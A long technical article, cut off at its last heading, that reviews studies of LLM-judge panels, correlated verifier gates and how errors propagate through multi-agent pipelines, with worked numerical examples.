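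The age of the judges is another reason for caution. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and stronger models have since replaced all nine. Newer judges might be less correlated. For the three newer judges that Peng and colleagues compared, φ was at most an estimated 0.24, which would make them worth at least 2.0 votes, compared with 1.69 for an average trio of Kohli's. But the task was also different, so the improvement may not come from the models. The ceiling of 2.6 votes is a result for one panel on one dataset. Any panel with a positive average correlation has a ceiling, and a few hundred labeled items are enough to estimate it. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

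### Why an earlier study favored panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. The researchers compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

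| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at about an eighth to a seventh of the price. But it did about as well as its own best member, which would have cost even less. Kohli describes the 2024 comparison as one between a panel and the average judge, which isn't quite accurate, since the main comparison was with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also weak at this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied too much on its own knowledge instead of comparing the two answers, and telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

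The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since in both a panel does about as well as its best member or somewhat worse. A panel is most useful when nobody knows which member is best, and in the 2024 study the best member changed from one set of questions to another. A mixed panel also reduces the effect of a model's favoritism toward itself. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each model's score was most inflated when it judged its own answers. On another, the panel's deviations from human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. For a company that uses judges to rank competing models, reducing favoritism could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

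### Better ways to combine the votes

A simple majority ignores what is known about the judges, so Kohli tested whether other rules could recover some of the lost accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without any correct answers, and gives more weight to judges that seem reliable. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct answers, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. None of these standard methods closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method chose weights to offset the correlations between judges. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

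The effective number of votes describes an average, but a rule for combining votes can also use information about which judges agree. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from judges worth about 2.2 votes is therefore too strong.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build such a rule. An Ising model is a tool from physics, originally for magnets whose atoms influence their neighbors. In this version, each judge's vote Jⱼ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the probability of a whole pattern of votes is proportional to

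exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The method fits one set of numbers for items whose true answer is yes and another for items whose true answer is no, then compares how likely the observed votes are under each set. It needs no labeled examples because it alternates between estimating the true answers and refitting the numbers.

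Suppose judges 2 and 3 usually agree when the true answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the majority is yes, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence for no. In a numerical example from the paper, a rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges are independent gives yes a probability of 96.8%, when the correct probability is 3.8%. The example is contrived, since two of its three judges are wrong more often than right. The paper also proves that a panel can carry information that no single judge has. If each judge's vote, taken alone, is no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to vote the same way only when the true answer is yes, a large enough panel reveals the answer almost perfectly.

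Real judges showed smaller but substantial gains. With six judges, accuracy at deciding whether a passage answered a question was 80% for a simple majority, 82% for a weighted vote and 90% for the Ising model. For detecting toxic comments the figures were 69%, 72% and 79%, and for spotting incorrect news summaries 60%, 61% and 68%. Balasubramanian and colleagues later reported gains of 6 to 10 points over a weighted vote with ten judges, in results presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Neither set of results compares the panel with its best single judge, the test that Kohli's panels failed. The method also requires estimating two numbers for every pair of judges, and the experiments with six judges used 1,000 to 3,000 items for this.

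*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers judges that give scores instead of votes. Its method uses patterns shared across judges to try to separate real quality from common biases, such as a preference for long answers. It reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 tests. By default, the method assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If the judges all respond more strongly to length, it will measure length instead of quality, so Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of human ratings. Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit as the others, but didn't test any of them.

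A single faulty judge can distort a panel's average. If two judges rate a report 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, and the third returns garbled text that the software records as two zeros, each average drops to 2.7. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' ratings. In this example, the geometric median stays at 4 for both accuracy and clarity.

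Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median by replacing 30% of the judges' ratings with random extremes. A panel of three small models then had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Without corruption, the geometric median increased error by at most 6.4%. Real failures were rarer for most judges. Unreadable outputs averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, though the smallest model reached 33%. Software can detect an unreadable output and ask again, so the method is most useful for bad scores that look normal. It offers no protection when most judges share a mistake, because the median then falls near the majority's scores. The researchers estimate that three of their judges are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

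### Asking the same judge again

The simplest panel is one judge asked several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same judge may pass a report on one reading and reject it on the next. Taking the majority verdict from several readings averages out this variation. Peng and colleagues tested this method with six models and found that accuracy rose mostly within the first three to five votes and then changed little. The gains were larger on long records of coding work than on research reports.

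The gains from extra votes level off because repetition helps only on items where the judge's verdict varies. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of items, always wrong on 10%, and wrong a fifth of the time on the remaining 20%. Its error rate is 14% with one vote, 12.1% with three, 11.2% with five and 10.4% with nine. It can't fall below 10%, because every vote on the always-wrong items is wrong. Any two readings by this judge have an error correlation of 0.73, so by the formula any number of readings is equivalent to at most 1.4 independent votes.

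Changing how judges are asked doesn't make their errors much more independent either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and increased the randomness of the answers, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. This changed some answers, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the judge's errors stayed more correlated with the rest of the panel's than they would have after the same amount of random change.

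If a judge sometimes overlooks a wrong total in the quarterly report, it will probably catch the error at least once in five readings, and if it catches the error in three or more, the majority vote will reject the report. But a judge that mistakes the customer deposit for revenue will probably do so in all five readings.

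## Checks in series and the errors that survive them

Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of catching the misclassified deposit on each reading. If the majority of five readings decides, the judge rejects the report about 6% of the time. If the five readings are gates in series, a single objection is enough to reject the report, and the rejection rate rises to 67%. Gates therefore make better use than votes of a checker that catches an error only occasionally.

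But the second gate receives only the reports that the first one passed, whereas every judge on a voting panel reads the same reports. The wrong reports that reach the second gate tend to be the hardest to catch.

### Why later gates catch less

Suppose half of the company's 500 wrong reports contain obvious errors, which any gate passes 10% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which any gate passes 50% of the time. The average false-accept rate is 30%.

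| Gates | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Share of arriving errors that the last gate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 31.25 | 48% |

The third gate is as good a checker as the first, but almost all the errors that reach it are subtle. If every error had the same 30% chance of passing each gate, three gates would leave only 13.5 wrong reports instead of 31.5.

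Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this selection effect into a theory of correlated gates, which Aksu had left as an open problem. In the theory, each wrong output has its own hidden false-accept rate α, the probability that any one gate passes it. Given that rate, the gates' verdicts are independent, so the output passes k gates with probability αᵏ. The share of all wrong outputs that pass k gates is the average of αᵏ, written mₖ. If the gates never reject a correct output, and the generator is right with probability p, then

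precision after k gates = p / (p + (1 − p) × mₖ)

When every error has the same α, this is Aksu's law for independent gates. When α varies, the average of αᵏ is larger than the average α raised to the power k, so more errors get through. The first gate is unaffected, because m₁ is the average α. Han proves that each later gate multiplies the odds by less than the one before.

### Working through the example

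Han's main example uses an average α of 0.3, a generator that is right half the time, and a correlation of 0.3 between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong output. This correlation is ρ = Var(α) / [ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)], where ᾱ is the average α. It is 0 when all errors are equally hard to catch and 1 when each error either always passes or never does.

The second gate takes only two lines of arithmetic, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

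variance of α = 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.063

m₂ = 0.3² + 0.063 = 0.153

The first gate passes 30% of the 500 wrong reports and the second passes 51% of those that remain, so 76.5 wrong reports get through both. Precision is therefore 500/576.5, or 86.7%, compared with 91.7% for independent gates.

The calculation for more than two gates requires the whole distribution of α. Han uses a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b) and its verdict correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). For the example, these formulas give a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. After j gates, the next gate passes a fraction (a + j)/(a + b + j) of the errors that reach it.

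| Gates | Share of arriving errors that the last gate passed | Wrong reports left | Precision | Precision if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 76.5 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 47.7 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 24.5 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 9.1 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

After five gates, 4.7% of accepted reports are wrong, about 20 times as many as the independent formula predicts. After ten gates, there are about 3,000 times as many as predicted. Reaching 99% precision takes 15 gates instead of the predicted four, and reaching 99.9% takes about 65 instead of six. When there are many gates, the error rate falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of gates, so doubling k divides the error rate by about three. If the gates were independent, doubling k would roughly square the error rate, for example from 1% to 0.01%.

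### The ceiling set by blind spots

Some errors may pass every gate. If 5% of the wrong reports are of this kind, 25 of the 500 go out however many gates the company adds, and precision can never exceed 500/525, or 95.2%. In general, if a share w of wrong outputs always passes, mₖ can't fall below w, so

highest possible precision = p / (p + (1 − p) × w)

All the gates together can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/w, here 20. With the same checker, the accuracy of accepted answers would be at most 99.4% if the generator were right 90% of the time, and at most 69% if it were right 10% of the time.

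Aksu derives a related limit from information theory. Gates that all read the same evidence can't together make a better decision than that evidence allows. For example, rereading the mislabeled extract from the accounts won't reveal that the deposit isn't revenue.

The size of real blind spots is uncertain. Han cites Tsui's average of 64.5% as evidence that they are large, but Tsui measured recovery from planted errors, not the share of real errors that a checker always passes.

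The average α and the correlation ρ don't determine the ceiling on precision either. Suppose 11.4% of errors always pass and each of the others passes a gate 21% of the time. The average α and ρ are both still 0.3, but precision after five gates is 89.7%, and it can't reach 90% however many gates are added. If instead 41% of errors never pass and each of the others passes a gate 51% of the time, both values are again 0.3, but precision after five gates is 98.0%. These are the lowest and highest precision possible after five gates with these values of α and ρ, and the 95.3% in Han's example comes from choosing a beta distribution. Similarly, the error correlation of each pair in Chen's pools of three models didn't determine how often all three were wrong.

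### When gates also reject correct answers

Real checkers reject some correct work too, such as a report that uses an unusual but valid accounting treatment. Han therefore gives each correct output its own hidden true-accept rate, β:

precision after k gates = p × average of βᵏ / (p × average of βᵏ + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

The correct reports that survive, like the wrong ones, are those the checker accepts most readily. Another check raises precision only if it passes a larger share of the surviving correct reports than of the surviving wrong ones.

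After many gates, nearly all the remaining outputs are ones that each gate was almost certain to accept. If such outputs are scarcer among the wrong outputs than among the correct ones, precision keeps rising toward 100%. If they are equally scarce in both groups, precision levels off, and if they are scarcer among the correct ones, it eventually falls toward zero. With beta distributions, a larger b means fewer outputs with a pass rate near 1, so precision rises toward 100% if b is larger for α than for β, levels off if b is equal for both, and eventually falls toward zero if b is smaller for α. Precision also levels off if some outputs in both groups always pass. If 60% of correct reports and 5% of wrong ones always passed, the gates would eventually multiply the odds that a report is correct by 12.

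Precision can fall even when the average gate is informative. In Han's example, α has the same distribution as before and β has a beta distribution with a = 8 and b = 4. The average gate passes 67% of correct reports and 30% of wrong ones, a multiplier of 2.2. The turning point is

k† = (aα × bβ − aβ × bα) / (bα − bβ) = (0.7 × 4 − 8 × 1.63) / (1.63 − 4) ≈ 4.3

and the best number of gates is the next whole number, five.

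| Gates | Correct reports left | Wrong reports left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 165 | 47.7 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 24.5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9.1 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 62.3% |

The fifth gate still raises precision slightly, because it passes 75.0% of the correct reports that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones. The sixth lowers it, because it passes 76.5% of the correct reports and 77.7% of the wrong ones. The formula that assumes the gates err independently predicts that precision reaches 98.2% after five gates and keeps rising steadily.

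The reversal can also happen with a lower false-alarm rate. If every correct report has a 90% chance of passing each gate, and α varies as before, precision peaks at 95.4% after 14 gates. The fifteenth gate passes 90% of both correct and incorrect reports, so precision stays the same, and later gates lower it. The first 14 gates reject 77% of the correct reports.

Generating new answers until one passes does not avoid this problem, although Han suggests it does because false alarms would then add time without reducing precision. In the example with 20 gates, about eight reports in every 1,000 pass, and about three of the eight are wrong. A company that kept generating would need about 120 attempts to get a report through, and that report would still have a 38% chance of being wrong. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes independent gates with retries, and the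 false-alarm rate remains in its formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

### How many gates to pay for

Suppose a correct report is worth U to the company, each gate costs c, and the gates raise no false alarms. Han shows that the best number of gates is then roughly

k* ≈ (U × κ × b / c)^(1/(b + 1))

where κ depends on the distribution of α and on how often the generator is right. In the main example κ is about 0.92. If a correct report is worth 1,000 times the price of a gate, the formula gives 16 gates, and adding up the gains gate by gate gives 15. With independent gates the best number would be six. If the report is worth a million times the price of a gate, the numbers are about 220 and 12.

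Correlation raises the best number of gates, even though it makes each one less useful, because earlier gates leave more errors for later ones to catch. This holds only if the remaining errors can be caught. In the case where 11.4% of errors always pass, which has the same average α and the same ρ, the best number of gates at a ratio of 1,000 is five. A company that knew only the average α and ρ couldn't tell whether to pay for five gates or 15.

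### Estimating the correlation from repeated verdicts

Han proposes measuring ρ by running the checker at least twice on each of a set of outputs known to be wrong. Suppose a company does this with 200 wrong reports. Of the 400 verdicts, 120 are acceptances, so m₁ is 0.3. Both verdicts are acceptances for 31 reports, so m₂ is 31/200, or 0.155. Then

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ × (1 − m₁)) = (0.155 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.31

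With 200 reports, the margin of error is about 0.14 in either direction.

α depends on the kind of error, so it should be measured on wrong reports that the generator itself wrote. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect false citations, three models caught 89% to 98% of the real-world examples but only 66% to 73% of those that GPT-5.1 wrote. A company that measured α on the real-world examples would get 0.02 to 0.11, but α for the GPT-5.1 citations was 0.27 to 0.34.

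Knowing which reports are wrong also makes it much easier to estimate the correlation and the error rates. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, prove that without this knowledge, estimating both together generally takes at least five verdicts per item. Even with ten, their simulated estimates were far too low when the correlation was high.

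The ceiling is harder to estimate than the correlation. With R verdicts per error, the company can estimate the average of α, α² and so on up to αᴿ, which covers R gates. To predict what happens with more gates, it has to assume a shape for the distribution of α, and the ceiling depends entirely on the upper end of that distribution. Han simulated two cases. In one, 10% of errors always pass, which puts the ceiling at 91%. In the other, the same 10% pass 97% of the time, so the ceiling is 100%. With five verdicts per error, the data look almost identical, since an error that passes 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all five. With 50 verdicts, that chance falls to 22%, and the two cases are easy to tell apart. The difference matters little to a company with only five gates, because most of these errors would get through either way.

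### Do the assumptions hold?

Han's tests used only simulated data. With 4,000 errors and a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted 95.4% precision after five gates, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulation generated its data from the theory's assumptions, so these results support the estimation method and not the theory.

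The main assumption is that every gate passes a given error at the same hidden rate. This is reasonable for repeated readings by one checker under fixed instructions, but not for gates that do different jobs. Suppose half of the wrong reports contain arithmetic errors and half contain classification errors. A ledger gate passes 10% of the arithmetic errors and 50% of the classification errors, and an accounting gate does the reverse. Each has an average α of 0.3, but together they pass only 5% of the wrong reports, fewer than the 9% that independence predicts. A single hidden rate can't represent this case because it can't produce a negative correlation between gates. Han acknowledges that gates from different model families need separate rates.

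For repeated readings, the correlation may be much higher than 0.3. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models (1 billion to 32 billion parameters) judge 150 answers to reasoning questions ten times each. They calculated the correlation separately among correct and incorrect answers, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and instructions. If α averaged 0.3 and followed a beta distribution, five gates would give a precision of 90.4% at a correlation of 0.50 and 78.8% at 0.93. One gate alone gives 76.9%, so at 0.93 the other four would add only 1.9 percentage points. However, the models weren't judging their own answers, and larger models may vary more between readings.

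### Gates in real pipelines

Some developers have assumed that repeated checks are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) checks each answer three times and treats the chance that a wrong answer passes all three as the cube of its chance of passing one. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, accept a mathematical proof only if the same checker passes it five times. With this pipeline, each of three models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang expected that a few more runs would catch almost any serious error the checker missed at first, but they didn't measure this.

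Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, measured the effect of repeated checks. They had GPT-5-mini check 300 human-graded proofs and rejected a proof if any of 12 readings found an error. Their score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. It rose from 0.78 with one reading to 0.87 with 12, while majority voting made almost no difference. A single reading accepted 92.3% of correct proofs. If the readings had been independent, only 38% of correct proofs would have passed all 12, and the score could not have exceeded 0.55. Correlation between readings therefore helped with correct proofs, because it kept false alarms from accumulating.

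Some of the remaining rejections counted as false alarms were justified. In a variant of the method, later readings focused on separate parts of the proof. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected in this variant but the graders had marked correct. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, six contained minor errors, and the objections to the other four were baseless.

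Repeated checking helped much less in *Verification Trap* (2026), which studied programming tasks that rest on a false premise. A checker wrote tests and used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. Using more than five tests lowered the rate of avoidable wrong choices by at most about three percentage points, and in one setting it made no difference. The extra tests tended to omit the same cases as the first ones, as one would expect if the checker had a blind spot.

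*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of survivor selection. It describes a system built from three versions of Nvidia's model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on worked examples of writing and checking proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each version checked the same 300 proofs eight times, and a proof counted as accepted only if all eight readings gave it full marks. A jury of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were correct. Working back from the reported percentages gives 123 correct proofs and 177 wrong ones, and the following counts.

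| Checkers that must all accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 56 | 95 | 62.9% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 22 | 44 | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 38 | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned and general | 6 | 30 | 83.3% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained | 2 | 23 | 92.0% |
| All three | 2 | 21 | 91.3% |

The general release accepted 32% of all the wrong proofs, but it accepted six of the eight that had passed the fine-tuned checker. Among the proofs that had passed both other checkers, it accepted the two wrong ones and rejected two correct ones. Adding it as a third check therefore lowered precision slightly, even though it accepted correct proofs at 2.4 times the rate of wrong ones over the whole set. Han's theory predicts this kind of harm. The reinforcement-trained checker was a much better second check, accepting only two of the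 eight wrong proofs that had passed the fine-tuned checker.

The evidence of harm comes from only four proofs, and the audit set contained an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs. One of the two wrong proofs that survived had lost one point for a formality. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer that a counterexample refutes, but it received full marks in all 24 readings.

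The jury may also have missed some of the same errors as the checkers. At the 2026 IMO, the system's internal checkers and the jury both gave its proofs about 32 points, while the official graders awarded 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to two proofs that the official graders gave one point each and both groups of models scored higher.

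## How an error passes from one model to the next

The gates described so far all check the same unchanged report. In many pipelines, though, each model makes something new from the previous model's output, so an error may have changed form by the time it reaches a later gate.

An error propagates when a model takes it from another model's output and it affects what the receiving model writes. Suppose one model, the analyst, counts a customer deposit as revenue and tells another, the writer, that revenue grew 12%. Four things can then happen to the error.

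| Fate | What the writer produces |
|---|---|
| Copied | "Revenue grew 12%." |
| Amplified | "Revenue grew 12% on strong demand in new markets", though the accounts contain nothing about demand |
| Transformed | "Growth comfortably beat expectations", which has no figure to compare with the ledger |
| Corrected | "Revenue grew 7%, excluding a $2 million deposit" |

A model can respond to one error in several ways at once, as when the writer copies the false figure and also invents a reason for it. Automatic scoring can also misclassify a correction as a copy. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions naming the wrong destination. When agents reported a teammate's mistake, the automatic judge counted the reports as their own hallucinations, meaning false statements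 presented as fact.

### Propagation or shared error

If the analyst and the writer both wrongly report 12%, the error has propagated only if the writer copied the figure from the analyst. The writer may instead have made the same mistake from the accounts alone. To find out, someone has to run the writer without the analyst's message.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested five receiving models on five sets of questions. Each receiver had enough evidence to answer by itself, and answered both with and without another model's message. Of the 2,667 questions that receivers answered correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong when given the message. The rate reached 32% for one combination of receiver and question set. In 77 of the 82 errors that the researchers examined in detail, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

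Their results on database queries include both kinds of failure. GPT-4o-mini was both sender and receiver, and the sender was wrong on 92 of 150 queries. The receiver failed on 75 of those 92 without the sender's message and on 86 with it, so most of the failures would have happened without any contact between the models. But the receiver could answer 17 of the 92 correctly alone, and the message led it to get 11 of those wrong.

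Labeling the message as unverified made no significant difference, and neither did an instruction to put the evidence first. The effect also persisted when the receiver answered before reading the message. In the written reasoning the researchers examined, receivers usually cited the right evidence but then followed the wrong answer.

Correct messages help, so blocking all messages isn't a good remedy. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A filter that removes suspect messages therefore has to be fairly precise. Gong and colleagues estimate that on the database queries, where the sender was usually wrong, at least 66% of the removed messages must be wrong for the filter to do more good than harm. On a question set where the sender erred only 13% of the time, the minimum is 94%.

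### Claims that grow as they travel

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured what happens to a claim over several handoffs. They started with claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Five small models in a row each wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had any evidence to check the claims against.

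| After five handoffs | Same model throughout | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unchanged | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Information added | 14.7% | 28.9% |
| Original claim contradicted | 11.4% | 20.7% |

The remaining claims had lost some or all of their meaning. In the mixed chain, the average share of unsupported added details in the text rose from 6% after the first model to 59% after the fifth. These results don't show that mixing models is harmful, because the models always ran in the same order and much of the damage came at the fourth model, Mistral 7B, where the share of claims with their meaning intact fell from 79% to 42%.

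### From a raw figure to approved prose

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied errors that become harder to check. Their pipeline had four GPT-4o-mini agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency. Only the researcher worked from the filings. On 140 questions, software altered 346 figures right after the researcher's stage, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

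The paper illustrates the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the analyst is given a figure of $71.2 billion and calculates an 8.3% increase. The writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no filings to consult, approves the result as a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

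At the start, looking up one number would expose the error. Checking the percentage later takes two numbers and a calculation. In the example, the previous year's cost was $65.7 billion, so the true cost fell by 4%. The writer has explained an increase that never happened, and correcting the $71.2 billion figure would not fix the percentage or the explanation.

Singh and Pawar tested two ways of detecting the false figures at each stage. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without reference data, and a simple program compared the numbers with correct values.

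| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o judge | Found by number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer made little difference because it mostly edited the writer's draft. In the final reports, neither method found 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%).

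Some of this decline may come from the writer leaving out false figures. The percentages are shares of all 346 false figures, so an omitted figure would probably count as undetected. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 97% of the false figures appeared in the researcher's output but only 66% in the writer's.

Stronger judges catch more errors at the first stage, but they still miss some. Among the other models tested there, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The judges caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a figure for a company's costs can be wrong by 15% and still look plausible to a model that can't consult the accounts.

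### Does the timing of a check decide?

In their main comparison, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: no checks, a check on the final report, and a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates compared numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
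| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens, but the experiment doesn't isolate timing. The end check could detect errors, but no agent came after it to correct them. Because the check couldn't change the report, its 2.3-point advantage over no check must be variation between runs. The 42-point gap between the end check and the gates is therefore a gap between a system that doesn't correct errors and one that does.

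A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for revision. In the first experiment, the number matcher still found 67.1% of the false figures in the final output, so an end check that could request revisions might have closed much of the gap. The better evidence for checking early is that the same matcher found 91.9% at the first stage, about 25 points more, though omitted figures may account for part of the difference.

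The gates also had the unusual advantage of access to the reference values. A company that already had the correct figures would have less need for a model to extract them. A real gate would have to find each figure in the filings and could make mistakes.

The three gates detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false figures, which gives escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Singh and Pawar multiply these to predict how many errors survive:

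0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of the false figures would survive, but 16.2% did. The paper attributes the difference to changes in how the agents wrote the numbers, such as rounding, which made the gates miss some errors. A larger problem is that multiplying the probabilities assumes the gates err independently. The first gate caught about 261 of the 346 false figures, and all three together caught 266, so the later gates caught only about five of the 85 that had escaped the first. That is 6%, when the formula predicts 57%. Overall, 23.1% of the false figures escaped every gate, more than twice the prediction. Only 16.2% reached the final report, presumably because the agents left some of them out.

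Han describes this selection effect, in which the errors that reach a later gate are the hardest to catch. Here, one gate at the first handoff would have caught nearly as many errors as three.

That result also depends on where the errors came from. Every false figure entered before the first gate, whereas in a real pipeline the analyst can miscalculate and the writer can misstate a correct result. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) distinguishes errors a model inherits from errors it makes itself. In its mathematical model, checking a model's inputs stops only inherited errors, so even perfect checks can't bring the error rate to zero.

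Errors that arise naturally can also go unnoticed for many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps, including handoffs, between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In a subset of the runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. Mistaking a deposit for revenue would count as a misread observation. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents caught an error early.

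### Corrections and warnings that get lost

Catching an error doesn't guarantee that the right figure replaces it. In 87 of the 266 gate interventions (32.7%) in the snowball experiment, the false value disappeared but the next agent didn't pass on the correction, which left a gap in the report. Only one intervention rejected a correct value.

These gaps probably explain some of the drop in quality score for reports from the gated pipeline. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could rate higher than an accurate one with a number missing. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because scores differed by 0.28 between the unchecked reports and those checked at the end, even though the same process produced both.

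Warnings can disappear in the same way. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeat an invented claim that comes from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o identified the problem in 97 scenarios. But when GPT-4o summarized the pages and then answered from its summary alone, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching its assessment of the sources as a separate label reduced that number to three.

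When a model labels sources incorrectly, the error usually carries into the answers that rely on those labels. GPT-4o-mini recognized that the sources were not independent in only 23 scenarios, and 73 answers still presented the claim as established when its own labels were attached. Jiao and colleagues also deliberately had a weak model label the sources for four answering models. The answers presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label wrongly described the sources as independent, and in none of the 236 cases where the label was right.

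Cao and Dou found a similar benefit from attaching a record of each claim's support, source, evidence and history. After five handoffs, 97.0% of claims kept their original meaning when the same model handled every stage, and 95.7% did in the mixed chain. A later checker could use the record to see that nothing supported the claims, although one model in the mixed chain returned the complete record only 65% of the time. The record didn't make the claims any truer, since the models received no new evidence.

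### A chain in which errors shrank

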